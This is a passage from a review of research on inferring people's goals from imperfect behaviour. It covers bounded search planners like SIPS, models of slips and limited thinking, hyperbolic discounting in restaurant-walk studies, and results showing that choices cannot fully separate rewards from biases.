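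|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 15.0 | 2.2 |

The more choices there are, the more a perfect planner would gain by finding out about the champagne, so they would have to like chocolate more to pass up the chance. With ten choices, the observer who assumes perfect planning concludes that the person likes chocolate about as much as champagne. The other observer can attribute the lack of curiosity to a short horizon, and so revises the estimate much less, to 15. If the person values chocolate at 12, this is still too high, but much closer than the first observer's estimate.

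The example leaves out two other explanations. The person might think champagne less likely than the observer supposes, but the book rules this out by letting the observer know their beliefs. They might also discount hyperbolically, which would discourage them from trying something new because it means giving up a little now for a later gain. With k = 1, someone who values chocolate at 12 would refuse to experiment even with ten choices ahead of them. A learning cut-off wouldn't explain this refusal, because one try reveals what the unknown option gives, and a planner who counts all ten rewards would see that trying it was worthwhile.

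### Searching until the budget runs out

A horizon limits how many steps ahead a planner looks, whereas a search budget limits how many situations it examines. In a corridor with no side doors, a planner that examines 39 situations can look 39 steps ahead. If there are three ways to go at every step and the planner checks every possibility, the same budget covers only three steps, since 3 + 9 + 27 = 39.

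The two models also differ when the goal is far away. If the only reward lies beyond the horizon, a planner with a reward cut-off has nothing to aim for and wanders about. People usually head for whatever looks promising. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a planner that does this. It repeats three steps:

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine.
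2. It searches until it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, and keeps the path to the last situation it examined.
3. It follows that partial plan to the end, then draws a new budget and plans again. It also replans if something unexpected happens.

In most of the tests, the average budget was 38. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. A* scores each situation s by f(s), the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The planner examines situations with probability

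P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

Here γ is the search noise, not the discount factor of earlier sections. With γ = 0.5, a situation that looks one step better than another is 7.4 times as likely to be examined next. With γ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The randomness affects only the planning, and the planner carries out its plan without error.

Many of the mistakes come from the planner's rough guess at the remaining distance. One of the test domains, *Doors, Keys & Gems*, is a maze in which an agent wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The planner guesses the distance to a gem as if the doors weren't there. In one example, the blue gem is behind two doors, and the agent has one key and could collect two more from the bottom of the maze. Opening the nearer door brings the agent closer to the gem, so a short search leads the agent to open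 it, which uses up its only key and leaves it permanently stuck.

### Following the plans as they unfold

To infer a goal from such behaviour, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, or SIPS. Like the filter for forgetful users described earlier, it keeps a set of weighted particles. Each particle is a guess at the goal together with a guess at the agent's current plan. For each new observation, the algorithm

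1. checks whether each particle's plan covers the present moment, and if it doesn't, draws a budget and extends the plan by searching towards that particle's goal;
2. moves the particle's imagined agent along its plan;
3. multiplies the particle's weight by how well the imagined situation matches the observed one;
4. copies the heavier particles and drops the lighter ones if a few of them have come to hold most of the weight.

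In the tests, being one square away from the real agent cut an imagined agent's weight by a factor of about 3,000. To avoid losing the true goal early, the algorithm can also revise particles after step 4. It proposes either a goal close to the agent's current position or a new plan starting from about the point where the imagined path diverged from the real one.

Step 1 reduces the computation required. An observer using standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning must work out what to do in every situation for every candidate goal before the first observation arrives. SIPS assumes that the agent plans as it goes along, so the observer can also work out plans as observations arrive.

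The agent that wastes its key shows why the model of planning matters. Softmax errors are rare when they are serious, and for an agent that wants the blue gem, no error is more serious than using up the key, so the softmax observer can't easily explain the action. It favoured the red gem, which was closer, even after the agent had opened the wrong door. Its estimate then stopped changing, because no gem was reachable and no action was better than another. SIPS inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem when the agent ignored the other keys and turned towards the door, and its estimate didn't change when the plan failed.

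In another example, the agent walks past a key, opens a door, and then goes back for the key, which it needs for a second door. SIPS first rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switched to the blue one when the agent turned round. The softmax observer kept giving the yellow gem a high probability because it modelled the walk back as a series of random errors.

A small group (eight people according to the main text, five according to the supplement) judged ten such sequences, six of which contained inefficient or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the softmax observer.

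### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how often each method found the right goal. Besides the maze, they tested the methods on a taxi delivering a passenger, an agent stacking lettered blocks into one of five words, and an attacker with 20 possible plans against a group of computer servers. The table gives the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first at the three-quarter point of the sequence, with the average computing time per step in brackets. The last column is for a softmax observer that received the situations in the test sequences in advance, which a real observer couldn't have.

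| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Softmax observer | Softmax observer with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The softmax observer outperforms SIPS on the taxi problem, which has only 125 possible situations. On the maze and the servers it does no better than guessing, because the problems are too large for it to solve. It needed 55 minutes to prepare for the maze, compared with about three seconds for SIPS. The two programs were written in different languages and ran on different computers, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but SIPS also examined far fewer situations in the maze, about 2,100 compared with 250,000.

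These figures are better evidence for the speed of SIPS than for its model of human error. The softmax observer with advance knowledge ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains, although SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability. Halfway through the block sequences, for instance, SIPS gave the right word an average probability of 0.83, against 0.29 for the softmax observer.

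SIPS does less well against a simpler method in the supplement. For each goal, this method calculates how much longer the agent's path has become than the shortest path, and treats the goal as exponentially less likely as that difference grows. On the inefficient sequences, it ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS did in every domain at the three-quarter mark, though it took between 3 and 12 times as long per step. It can't handle dead ends, because it assumes that the agent can always still reach the goal. In the example with the blue gem, it eventually gave all three gems the same probability. Few of the test sequences could contain a dead end, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, so the accuracy figures hardly measure what SIPS was mainly built to do.

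The tests also favoured SIPS because the inefficient sequences came from the same planning model that SIPS inverts, with the same settings. To see how much this mattered, the researchers asked five volunteers, all from MIT, to solve 30 problems each, 15 with the maze and 15 with the blocks. Three-quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of the maze problems and 73% of the block problems, both well above chance. Compared with the simulated sequences, accuracy was slightly higher for the maze but clearly lower for the blocks.

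### Slips and misspellings

The agents in SIPS always know what they want and do what they planned. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) relaxes both assumptions. At each step, the agent has a small probability of deviating from its planned action, such as by dropping a block in the wrong place. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. Someone stacking blocks to spell "pear" might build "paer", notice, and correct it.

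The observer then has to judge which of several kinds of mistake is most likely. Someone who turns back for their keys after one step out of the house probably took that step by accident, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys.

The misspelled word shows what happens without this extension. The blocks stand in a tower that reads "paer" from top to bottom. Turning it into "pear" takes six moves, because the E has to come off the R before the A can go there. "Reap" takes only four, because the agent can restack the blocks in reverse order. The softmax observer therefore gave "reap" a higher probability. Both people and the full model identified "pear" as soon as the four letters were in the tower.

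Alanqary and colleagues compared the models with people's judgements in two experiments, each with 16 sequences. They analysed answers from 18 people for the maze and 27 for the blocks. The full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks. The correlations were lower for the softmax observer and for versions of the full model that left out one kind of mistake. The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise this correlation, but the full model also did better across most other settings.

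The results for each kind of mistake are less one-sided. For slips in the maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model. The softmax observer also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves, which looks much like a slip. A model of limited search is most useful when the agent follows a bad plan for some time before noticing, or can't undo it at all.

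People didn't need to identify a mistake to infer the goal behind the actions. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about the last two sequences each had watched. When there was a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the block task, but they identified slips in the block task correctly only 20% of the time. An observer that considers several kinds of mistake can likewise infer the right goal while unsure which mistake it has seen.

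### Inferring the budget itself

SIPS uses the same distribution of search budgets for everyone. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the distribution from behaviour, separately for each person or group. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though that route isn't longer. Softmax choice can't explain the change, because it depends only on the value of each route, which hasn't changed. An agent that can search only a few positions ahead would behave this way.

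In their model, the person draws a budget β for each decision, runs a planning procedure for β steps, and acts on the result. The observer doesn't see β, so the probability of an action is an average over all the budgets the person might have used:

P(a | s) = Σ p(β) × P(a | s, R, β)

The observer looks for the reward function R and the budget distribution p(β) that make the recorded actions most likely. Suppose a deep search finds the best move in some position with probability 0.9, and a shallow search with probability 0.1. If a player makes that move 70% of the time, they are searching deeply about three-quarters of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

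Trying every budget separately would take too long, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime* procedures, which can stop at any point and give an answer. A 20-step search also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps, so a single run covers all 20 budgets.

They first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, whereas the noise levels inferred by a softmax model didn't differ significantly between the agents. It also predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the softmax model. Guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time, so the softmax model is a weak baseline here. Jacob and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. If so, the method inferred how far ahead the agents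 looked more reliably than what they wanted, even though the agents fit its assumptions exactly.

The second test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. A speaker who would normally say "purple" may say "blue" if another of the colours is a more typical purple. To do this, the speaker has to think about how the listener will understand the word, and the budget is the number of steps of such thinking. The inferred budgets made sense, since speakers seemed to think about the listener only when the colours were very similar, and the least successful pairs never seemed to do so.

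However, accounting for the budgets hardly helped the model infer the goal, which in this game is the colour the speaker has in mind. With separate budgets for each skill level, the model picked the right colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model with softmax noise and 83.3% for one that took every description literally. With separate budgets for each level of difficulty, its accuracy was 82.7%, slightly worse than both. The observer can see all three colours, so a better model of the speaker had little left to explain.

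In chess, Jacob and colleagues took the goal as given, since players want to win. They trained a model of good positions and likely moves on about six million human moves, then used another 75,000 moves to infer budgets, meaning the number of positions a standard search procedure examines. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed for the game. Players tend to meet opponents of similar strength, so the first two trends may partly be the same one. The effect of time is stronger evidence that the inferred budgets reflect how much players think, because the clock directly limits thinking time.

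The model again predicted only slightly better than the alternatives. It predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% for a search of fixed length and 42.1% for a model that imitated human moves without search. As with the forgetful users in *More Than Irrational*, the experiment shows that an observer can learn about a person's limits when it already knows that person's goal.

How hard someone thinks may depend on how much they care, which is a difficulty for all these methods. Jacob and colleagues expect chess players to plan for longer against strong opponents. But in both their model and SIPS, the planning budget doesn't depend on how much the person values the goal. Someone who spends five seconds on a menu and orders something they don't enjoy may be bad at choosing, or may not care much what they have for lunch. An observer who attributes the hasty choice to a small budget would miss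 what it reveals about their preferences.

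## How well goals are recovered when the bias model is right

Most of the models described so far add one failing at a time. In their 2016 restaurant study, Evans and colleagues combined false belief and hyperbolic discounting in one model, used it to infer a walker's preferences from short walks across a map, and asked people to judge the same walks.

### Past the doughnut shop

The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, one slightly nearer the start than the other. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some one step later, so the model can represent both food that is tempting in the moment and food that someone is glad to have eaten.

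To see how the naive and sophisticated routes arise, suppose that k = 1, a doughnut is worth 5 on arrival, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 9 a step later. Ignoring the effort of walking, the discounted values are:

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4 | 1.00 | |
| Farther doughnut shop | 5 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
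| Café, by the short route past the farther doughnut shop | 7 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| Café, by the long route | 9 | 1.02 | |

A naive walker sets off for the café by the short route and gives in at the farther doughnut shop. This is an odd choice for someone who prefers doughnuts, because the other doughnut shop is closer. A sophisticated walker knows that the short route will end in a doughnut worth only 0.83, so they take the long route. Without a long route, they would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

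Each walk occurs only when the café's later benefit is within a narrow range. The naive walker heads for the nearer doughnut shop if the benefit is below 6.75, and resists the doughnuts on the way to the café if it is above 10. The sophisticated walker takes the long way round only if the benefit is between 8.8 and 10. Above 10, they take the short route because they correctly expect to resist.

Evans and colleagues' model infers all the parameters together from the walks. From the naive walk, it infers that the walker either chooses very noisily or is naive. If the walker is naive, the café must be worth more to them than a doughnut, but not too much more.

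In the sophisticated walk, the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it. They may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. As with Harold's walk to the library, the walk is evidence of what they wanted only if they thought the shop was open. The café's value and k are also linked, since a mild discounter who loved the café would have trusted themselves on the short route. An observer who reported only a best guess for each parameter would miss these links.

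In the hardest case, the observer sees the same person on three walks. Two end at a doughnut shop, and the third takes the long route to the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and this rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise, so its predictions about the next walk are vague.

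Combining the three walks requires assuming that the person chooses the same way each time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, like several later researchers, make this assumption. A person who gave in on Monday might learn from it and take the long way on Tuesday.

### What people made of the same walks

In the first experiment, 120 people judged the naive or the sophisticated walk by rating four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. They gave lower ratings to wanting a change, enjoying a long walk and simply liking doughnuts. But the set-up left few plausible alternatives to temptation. Participants knew that the walker had accurate information, which ruled out false belief, and they had already seen two earlier walks that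 correctly suggested a preference for the café.

The second experiment removed this help. People saw a single walk, without knowing what the walker believed or had chosen before, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk and 40 explained the sophisticated one. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences were now more common than those based on time inconsistency. In the naive walk, for example, people suggested that the walker didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open, or liked the farther one better.

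The model ranked time inconsistency low as well, because of the delicate balance described above. If the café's later benefit is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20, only 16% of those values would produce the naive walk in the example, and 6% the sophisticated one. Bayes' rule gives more weight to explanations that would produce the walk under a wider range of values. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk, but with only four to rank, this just means they agreed on which one came last.

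The third experiment showed 50 people the three walks and asked which food the person preferred. Twenty-seven (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is one standard error, and the usual 95% margin for 27 out of 50 is about 14 points. With either margin, the result is compatible with people answering by coin toss.

This result counts against the idea that people simply assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what they like best, since about half the participants didn't. But it is weak evidence for the model. The 54% is a share of people and the 0.59 is a probability, so their closeness means little. If all 50 participants had assigned the same probabilities as the model and named the likelier preference, all 50 would have named the café. Nobody asked these participants for their reasons, so it also isn't clear that those who chose the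 café had temptation in mind.

### How good the judges are

Like Baker and colleagues' studies, all three experiments measure only agreement with human judges, because there was no real walker whose tastes could be checked. Evans and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people are experienced at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings, but they also say that finding another benchmark is a priority for future work.

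Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, later ran something close to a test of how accurately human judges infer goals. They showed 100 people the paths of simulated walkers whose goals the researchers had set. Each walker crossed three small grids containing a pink goal and a yellow one. Some of the obstacles had notches that a walker could pass through, but half the walkers didn't notice them.

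| Simulated walker | People who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 70% |

In the last case, the walker could reach the pink goal in only one grid and went to the yellow one in the other two. An observer that inferred both the goal and what the walker had noticed identified the goal correctly, while one that assumed every walker noticed the notches was confident in the wrong goal.

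People did well, but the instructions had in effect given them the correct bias model by telling them that everyone goes to their preferred colour if it seems accessible, and that some people overlook the notches. Even so, 30% got the hard case wrong. The walker in that case is like the doughnut eater, because both reach what they prefer on only one trip in three. Human judges therefore seem least reliable in the cases where a model of human failings would be most useful.

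### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A modeller who simulates the demonstrator knows the true reward function and doesn't have to rely on judges. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulation in *Human irrationality* because testing the method on real people would be circular. The experimenter would first have to find out what those people want, which would require assumptions about their biases.

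Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the average of [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Chan and colleagues produce each bias by changing one part of it:

| Part changed | Bias | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Random error | Softmax choice with noise parameter β |
| Probabilities of the next states | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale |
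| Probabilities of the next states | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each by exp(ω × the value of that outcome) and rescale |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Compress large gains and losses, and weight losses by c |
| Adding present and future | Extremal bias | Care about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia | Lower γ, or look only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Divide r + V by 1 + kV |

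(The last line is a shortcut that discounts according to how much the future is worth, not how far away it is, so it differs from the planners described earlier.)

Chan and colleagues tested these demonstrators on 20 small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the demonstrator's bias and its exact strength, and applied Bayes' rule to records of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer inferred the reward more accurately than from rational behaviour. The researchers had expected a perfectly rational demonstrator to be the easiest to infer the reward from. With 30 steps, moderately strong optimism gave the most accurate inferences.

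The "illusion of control" with n = 0.1 was second best. This setting is really the opposite of an illusion of control, since a person treats an outcome with a probability of 0.8 as having a probability of only 0.53. These are the best settings for each bias, chosen after the results were known. Many other settings made inference harder, particularly extreme ones. Some biases therefore help in some amounts, but this doesn't show that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

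Behaviour reveals a reward function only if a different reward function would have led to different behaviour. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a second, smaller reward is worth either 1 or 0. A rational planner goes round the hole to the large reward in both cases, so the observer can't learn what the small one is worth. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can infer its value.

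Random error can help in the same way. If one option is worth θ, which is positive, and the other is worth nothing, a perfect planner always takes the first, so its choices reveal nothing more about θ. A softmax planner with β = 1 takes the first option 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. Given enough choices, an observer who knows β can work out θ from how often the planner picks the worse option. Chan and colleagues prove that in such cases the softmax planner's choice probabilities determine the reward completely, while the perfect planner's choices don't narrow it down at all.

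A similar effect appears in a driving simulator. A driver wants to merge into the next lane and places one of four weights on keeping up speed. With a planning horizon of 7 steps, the driver merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing about it. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cares enough about speed overtakes by going off the road. The observer's typical probability for the true weight then rises from 0.25 to 0.50 for a horizon of 3 and to 0.44 for a horizon of 5. We would expect these figures if overtaking separated two of the four weights from the other two at a horizon of 3, and one from the other three at a horizon of 5. The observer would then learn which group the driver's weight belongs to, but could not distinguish between weights within a group.

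Laidlaw and Russell (2021) reach a related result for rational decision makers in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor's values are described by one number, c, which is the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from leaving a heart attack untreated. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would act alike and their decisions would reveal nothing about c. When some diagnoses are uncertain, an observer can estimate c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts treating. The number of decisions needed grows in proportion to 1/(pε), where ε is the desired precision and p is how densely the cases cluster around the threshold, so the observer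 needs ten times as many decisions if cases near the threshold are ten times rarer.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

The gains above are for an observer that knows the demonstrator's bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that treated every demonstrator as a softmax planner with β = 10. This assumption harmed inference much more than any difference between the biases did, and could leave the observer further from the truth than ignoring the behaviour would have.

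An observer that misinterprets a choice can do worse than one that never saw it. Suppose a short-sighted person always takes a nearby reward, and a second reward, equally likely to be large or small, is too far away for them to consider. The choice gives no information about the distant reward's size, but a softmax observer treats it as a rejection of that reward and becomes 95% sure that the reward is small. Half the time this is right and the observer scores slightly better than at 50%, but the other half it has given the truth a probability of only 0.05. Chan and colleagues score observers by the average of −log(probability given to the truth), so lower is better. This observer scores 1.52, while one that stayed at 50% would score 0.69.

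In many of the tests, an observer given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than the softmax observer. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as a low γ for someone with a fixed horizon.

The comparison puts softmax choice at a slight disadvantage, because the observer couldn't adjust β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting β to the person improved the inferred rewards when the unmodelled bias was myopia or extremal bias, but made no difference when it was optimism. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value learned in one setting didn't carry over well to the next.

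### The price of a longer catalogue

Chan and colleagues' observer knew which bias was present. A real observer has to consider several possible biases. Evans notes in his thesis that preferences become harder to infer once some of a person's beliefs *might* be false or some of their plans inefficient, whether or not they are.

If someone goes to the farther doughnut shop, an observer who considers only false belief as a possible bias will conclude that this person likes doughnuts and didn't know about the nearer shop. Suppose the observer also considers naive discounting, with equal prior probability. If half of all possible preferences would lead an ignorant walker to that shop, and 16% would lead a naive one there, the probability that the person really prefers the café is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.5) = 0.24. Considering both biases therefore lowers the observer's well-founded confidence if the person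 does love doughnuts, but prevents certainty in the wrong answer if they were on their way to the café.

More behaviour can often restore the confidence, but only if it helps the observer tell the explanations apart. Someone who takes the same route after a friend has mentioned the nearer shop can no longer be ignorant of it, whereas seeing the same walk repeated without that conversation wouldn't rule ignorance out. Laidlaw and Russell find a similar difficulty in their medical example, where a doctor might ignore some of the test results. If the observer knows which ones, c is about as easy to learn as from a perfect doctor. If not, the observer also has to work out what the doctor is ignoring, which is harder but still possible under certain conditions.

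Including the right bias in the model doesn't guarantee a good estimate of someone's goals either. In an example from Evans and colleagues' slides, you promise a friend comments on a paper and then do nothing for a week. Even an observer who allows for discounting infers that you don't value helping very much, because that would still explain your inaction well.

Even when the goal is known, a bias, like a reward, can't be inferred if it doesn't change behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* tests its method on 1,000 simulated drivers who differed in how readily they noticed ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered these biases well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars. The paper explains that the penalty for hitting a parked car is large enough to outweigh the bias, so drivers with different biases pay attention to parked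 cars anyway.

### Tests on real people with known goals

The strongest test would use real behaviour from people whose goals the researchers know independently, but such tests are rare. Two of them, both on limited thinking, appeared earlier in this report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner usually identified the goals of five volunteers solving puzzles, but the budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred hardly helped to identify which colour a speaker had in mind. For false beliefs, Gong and Zhang compared their inferences with what two groups of 12 people said they cared about.

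*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* comes closer to directly testing whether a better behavioural model makes inferred goals more accurate. Ten people played Lunar Lander with the landing pad in known places, and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate their play and used it as the demonstrator. They then inferred where the pad was from the program's play, using behavioural models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error. This is encouraging, but the best model was a copy of the behaviour and needed no theory of why people crash, so the result doesn't show that a hand-written list of failings would get close enough to help.

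*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes a planned experiment to infer the goals of 20 people moving around a grid, after learning from other tasks what mistakes each person tended to make. The human data had not yet been collected when the paper was written.

There seem to be no tests of this kind for hyperbolic discounting, and it is hard to see how to run one. An experimenter can tell someone where to land a spacecraft, but can't assign them a wish to give up smoking. The nearest thing is Enke and colleagues' experiment with shrinking payments, in which the participants' goal was presumably just to get the most money. An observer whose model included hyperbolic discounting could have recovered that goal, but would have attributed the participants' errors to impatience even though the experiment involved no waiting.

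## What behaviour cannot settle between goals and biases

Most of the observers described so far started with a lot of information. The one watching the procrastinator, for instance, knew the exact penalty for each day of work or waiting, and only had to infer the size of the final reward. Without such information, several reward functions may fit a person's behaviour equally well, even if the observer has an unlimited record of it and exactly the right behavioural model. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. The extreme case for a perfect planner is Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. A softmax planner's behaviour reveals more, because its errors show how much better one option is than another, but more than one reward function can still fit it.

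### Rewards that produce the same choices

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences in value. If the value of every option rises by 5, the person chooses each option with the same probability as before. An observer of someone choosing among three options can therefore learn two differences in value, but not how good the situation is overall.

Suppose someone at home can stay in or travel into town. In town they choose between a concert and a film, and then the evening ends. Let α = 1, and suppose they expect to pick the better of the two once in town. The table shows three possible reward functions and the value each gives to going out when the person decides at home.

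| | Original | Shaped for a patient planner | Shaped for a hyperbolic discounter, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey into town | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Concert | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Film | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Staying in | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Going out, undiscounted | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Going out, discounted with k = 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |

The second column adds 5 to the journey and takes 5 off everything in town. A patient planner behaves the same way under both columns, since going out is still worth 10 and the concert is still 2 better than the film. This kind of change is called *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and lowers the value of every action in that state by that amount:

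Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

The choices of a softmax planner who discounts exponentially determine the reward function only up to potential shaping. Here the potential is 5 in town and 0 at home, and Q is the value of an action, including what follows it. The remaining ambiguity does little harm, because a helper who learned the second column instead of the first would still tell a patient person to go out.

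A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 behaves differently under the second column. From home, the 5 points lost in town count as only 2.5, so going out looks better than before. Cancelling the 5 points gained on the journey requires taking 10 points off everything in town, as in the third column. Under both the first and third columns, the person goes out 12% of the time and, once in town, picks the concert 88% of the time, so watching more of these evenings won't distinguish those two columns.

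But the undiscounted total for going out is 10 in the first column and 5 in the third, compared with 6 for staying in. A helper who takes the undiscounted total as the person's goal should encourage the first person to go out and let the third stay home. Both sets of tastes are plausible, since the first person dislikes the journey but loves concerts, while the third enjoys the journey and doesn't much care about the concert.

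### The general result for inconsistent planners

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens widely. They define *naive* and *sophisticated potential shaping* by the equation above, with Q calculated as a naive or a sophisticated planner would calculate it. In any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, a naive planner's softmax choices determine the reward function up to naive shaping, and a sophisticated planner's determine it up to sophisticated shaping. Every set of potentials gives another reward function that fits the same choices, so the choices always leave one number per state undetermined. These reward functions have no simple formula, unlike those under exponential discounting, but one can construct them by working backwards from the end of the task.

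Their next result concerns a helper who wants to plan consistently on the person's behalf. For any true reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best plan for an exponential discounter with factor γ. This holds under two conditions:

- The person's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one state other than the end of the task. Nearly every environment meets this condition.
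- The person's weight on a reward one step away, d(1), differs from γ.

A helper who wants to ignore the person's discounting uses the undiscounted total, which corresponds to γ = 1. A hyperbolic discounter has d(1) = 1/(1+k), which is below 1 whenever k is above zero, so the second condition always holds for this helper.

The helper could avoid this by setting γ to 1/(1+k), but the problem would remain at longer delays. With k = 1 and γ = 0.5, the two curves agree one step ahead but give weights of 0.33 and 0.25 two steps ahead. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity leads to different plans in some environments unless the curves agree at every delay the task could involve. This second result also covers people with a short planning horizon.

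The ambiguity between goals and biases isn't a problem when helping an exponential discounter, because the helper can plan with the same discount curve as the person. Plans made with a hyperbolic curve are inconsistent over time, so someone helping a hyperbolic discounter has to plan with a different curve. An observer who only wants to predict the same person's behaviour in the same setting doesn't need to change the curve, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the predictions.

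The theorems show that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. That function can assign a different value to every combination of state, action and next state. The reward functions in the restaurant maps of Evans and colleagues were much more restricted, with a few unknown utilities for the restaurants and the same penalty for every step. In the evening example, an observer who knew that the journey was worth −2 could rule out the third column, but would have to learn that value from something other than the person's choices.

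### When the discounting is unknown too

Skalse and Abate's observer knows the person's discount curve, but economists usually have to estimate it from records such as purchases or medical appointments. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend a result of Magnac and Thesmar (2002) to sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters. They show that for any present-bias factor β and any long-run factor δ, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) concludes from the original result that choices alone can never refute such a model. The person in the evening example could even be perfectly patient, because someone who doesn't discount and who values the journey at 2, the concert at 2, the film at 0 and staying in at 6 also goes out 12% of the time.

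For each β and δ, the set of utilities is unique only because economists set the utility of one option to zero in every state. This assumption removes the freedom that potential shaping describes. Abbring and colleagues say that it is substantive and that choices can't test it. In the evening example, suppose an economist knows that k = 1 and sets the utilities of both staying in and the film to zero. The observed choices then imply −3 for the journey and 2 for the concert. The undiscounted total for going out is −1, so the economist would advise staying in, which is bad advice if the first column gives the true utilities.

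To estimate β and δ, economists look for *exclusion restrictions*, which are pairs of situations where an option feels the same now but leads to different futures. Suppose two women would find a breast scan equally unpleasant, but one has a higher risk of cancer. The more her higher risk raises her chances of going, the more weight she must give to the future. Estimating both β and δ requires at least two such comparisons. In a three-period example from Abbring and colleagues, a comparison in period 2 reveals only the product βδ, which is the weight a person in period 2 gives to period 3. Separating β from δ also takes a comparison in period 1, when two periods still lie ahead. In longer problems, several pairs of values for β and δ may fit the same behaviour, but usually only a finite number.

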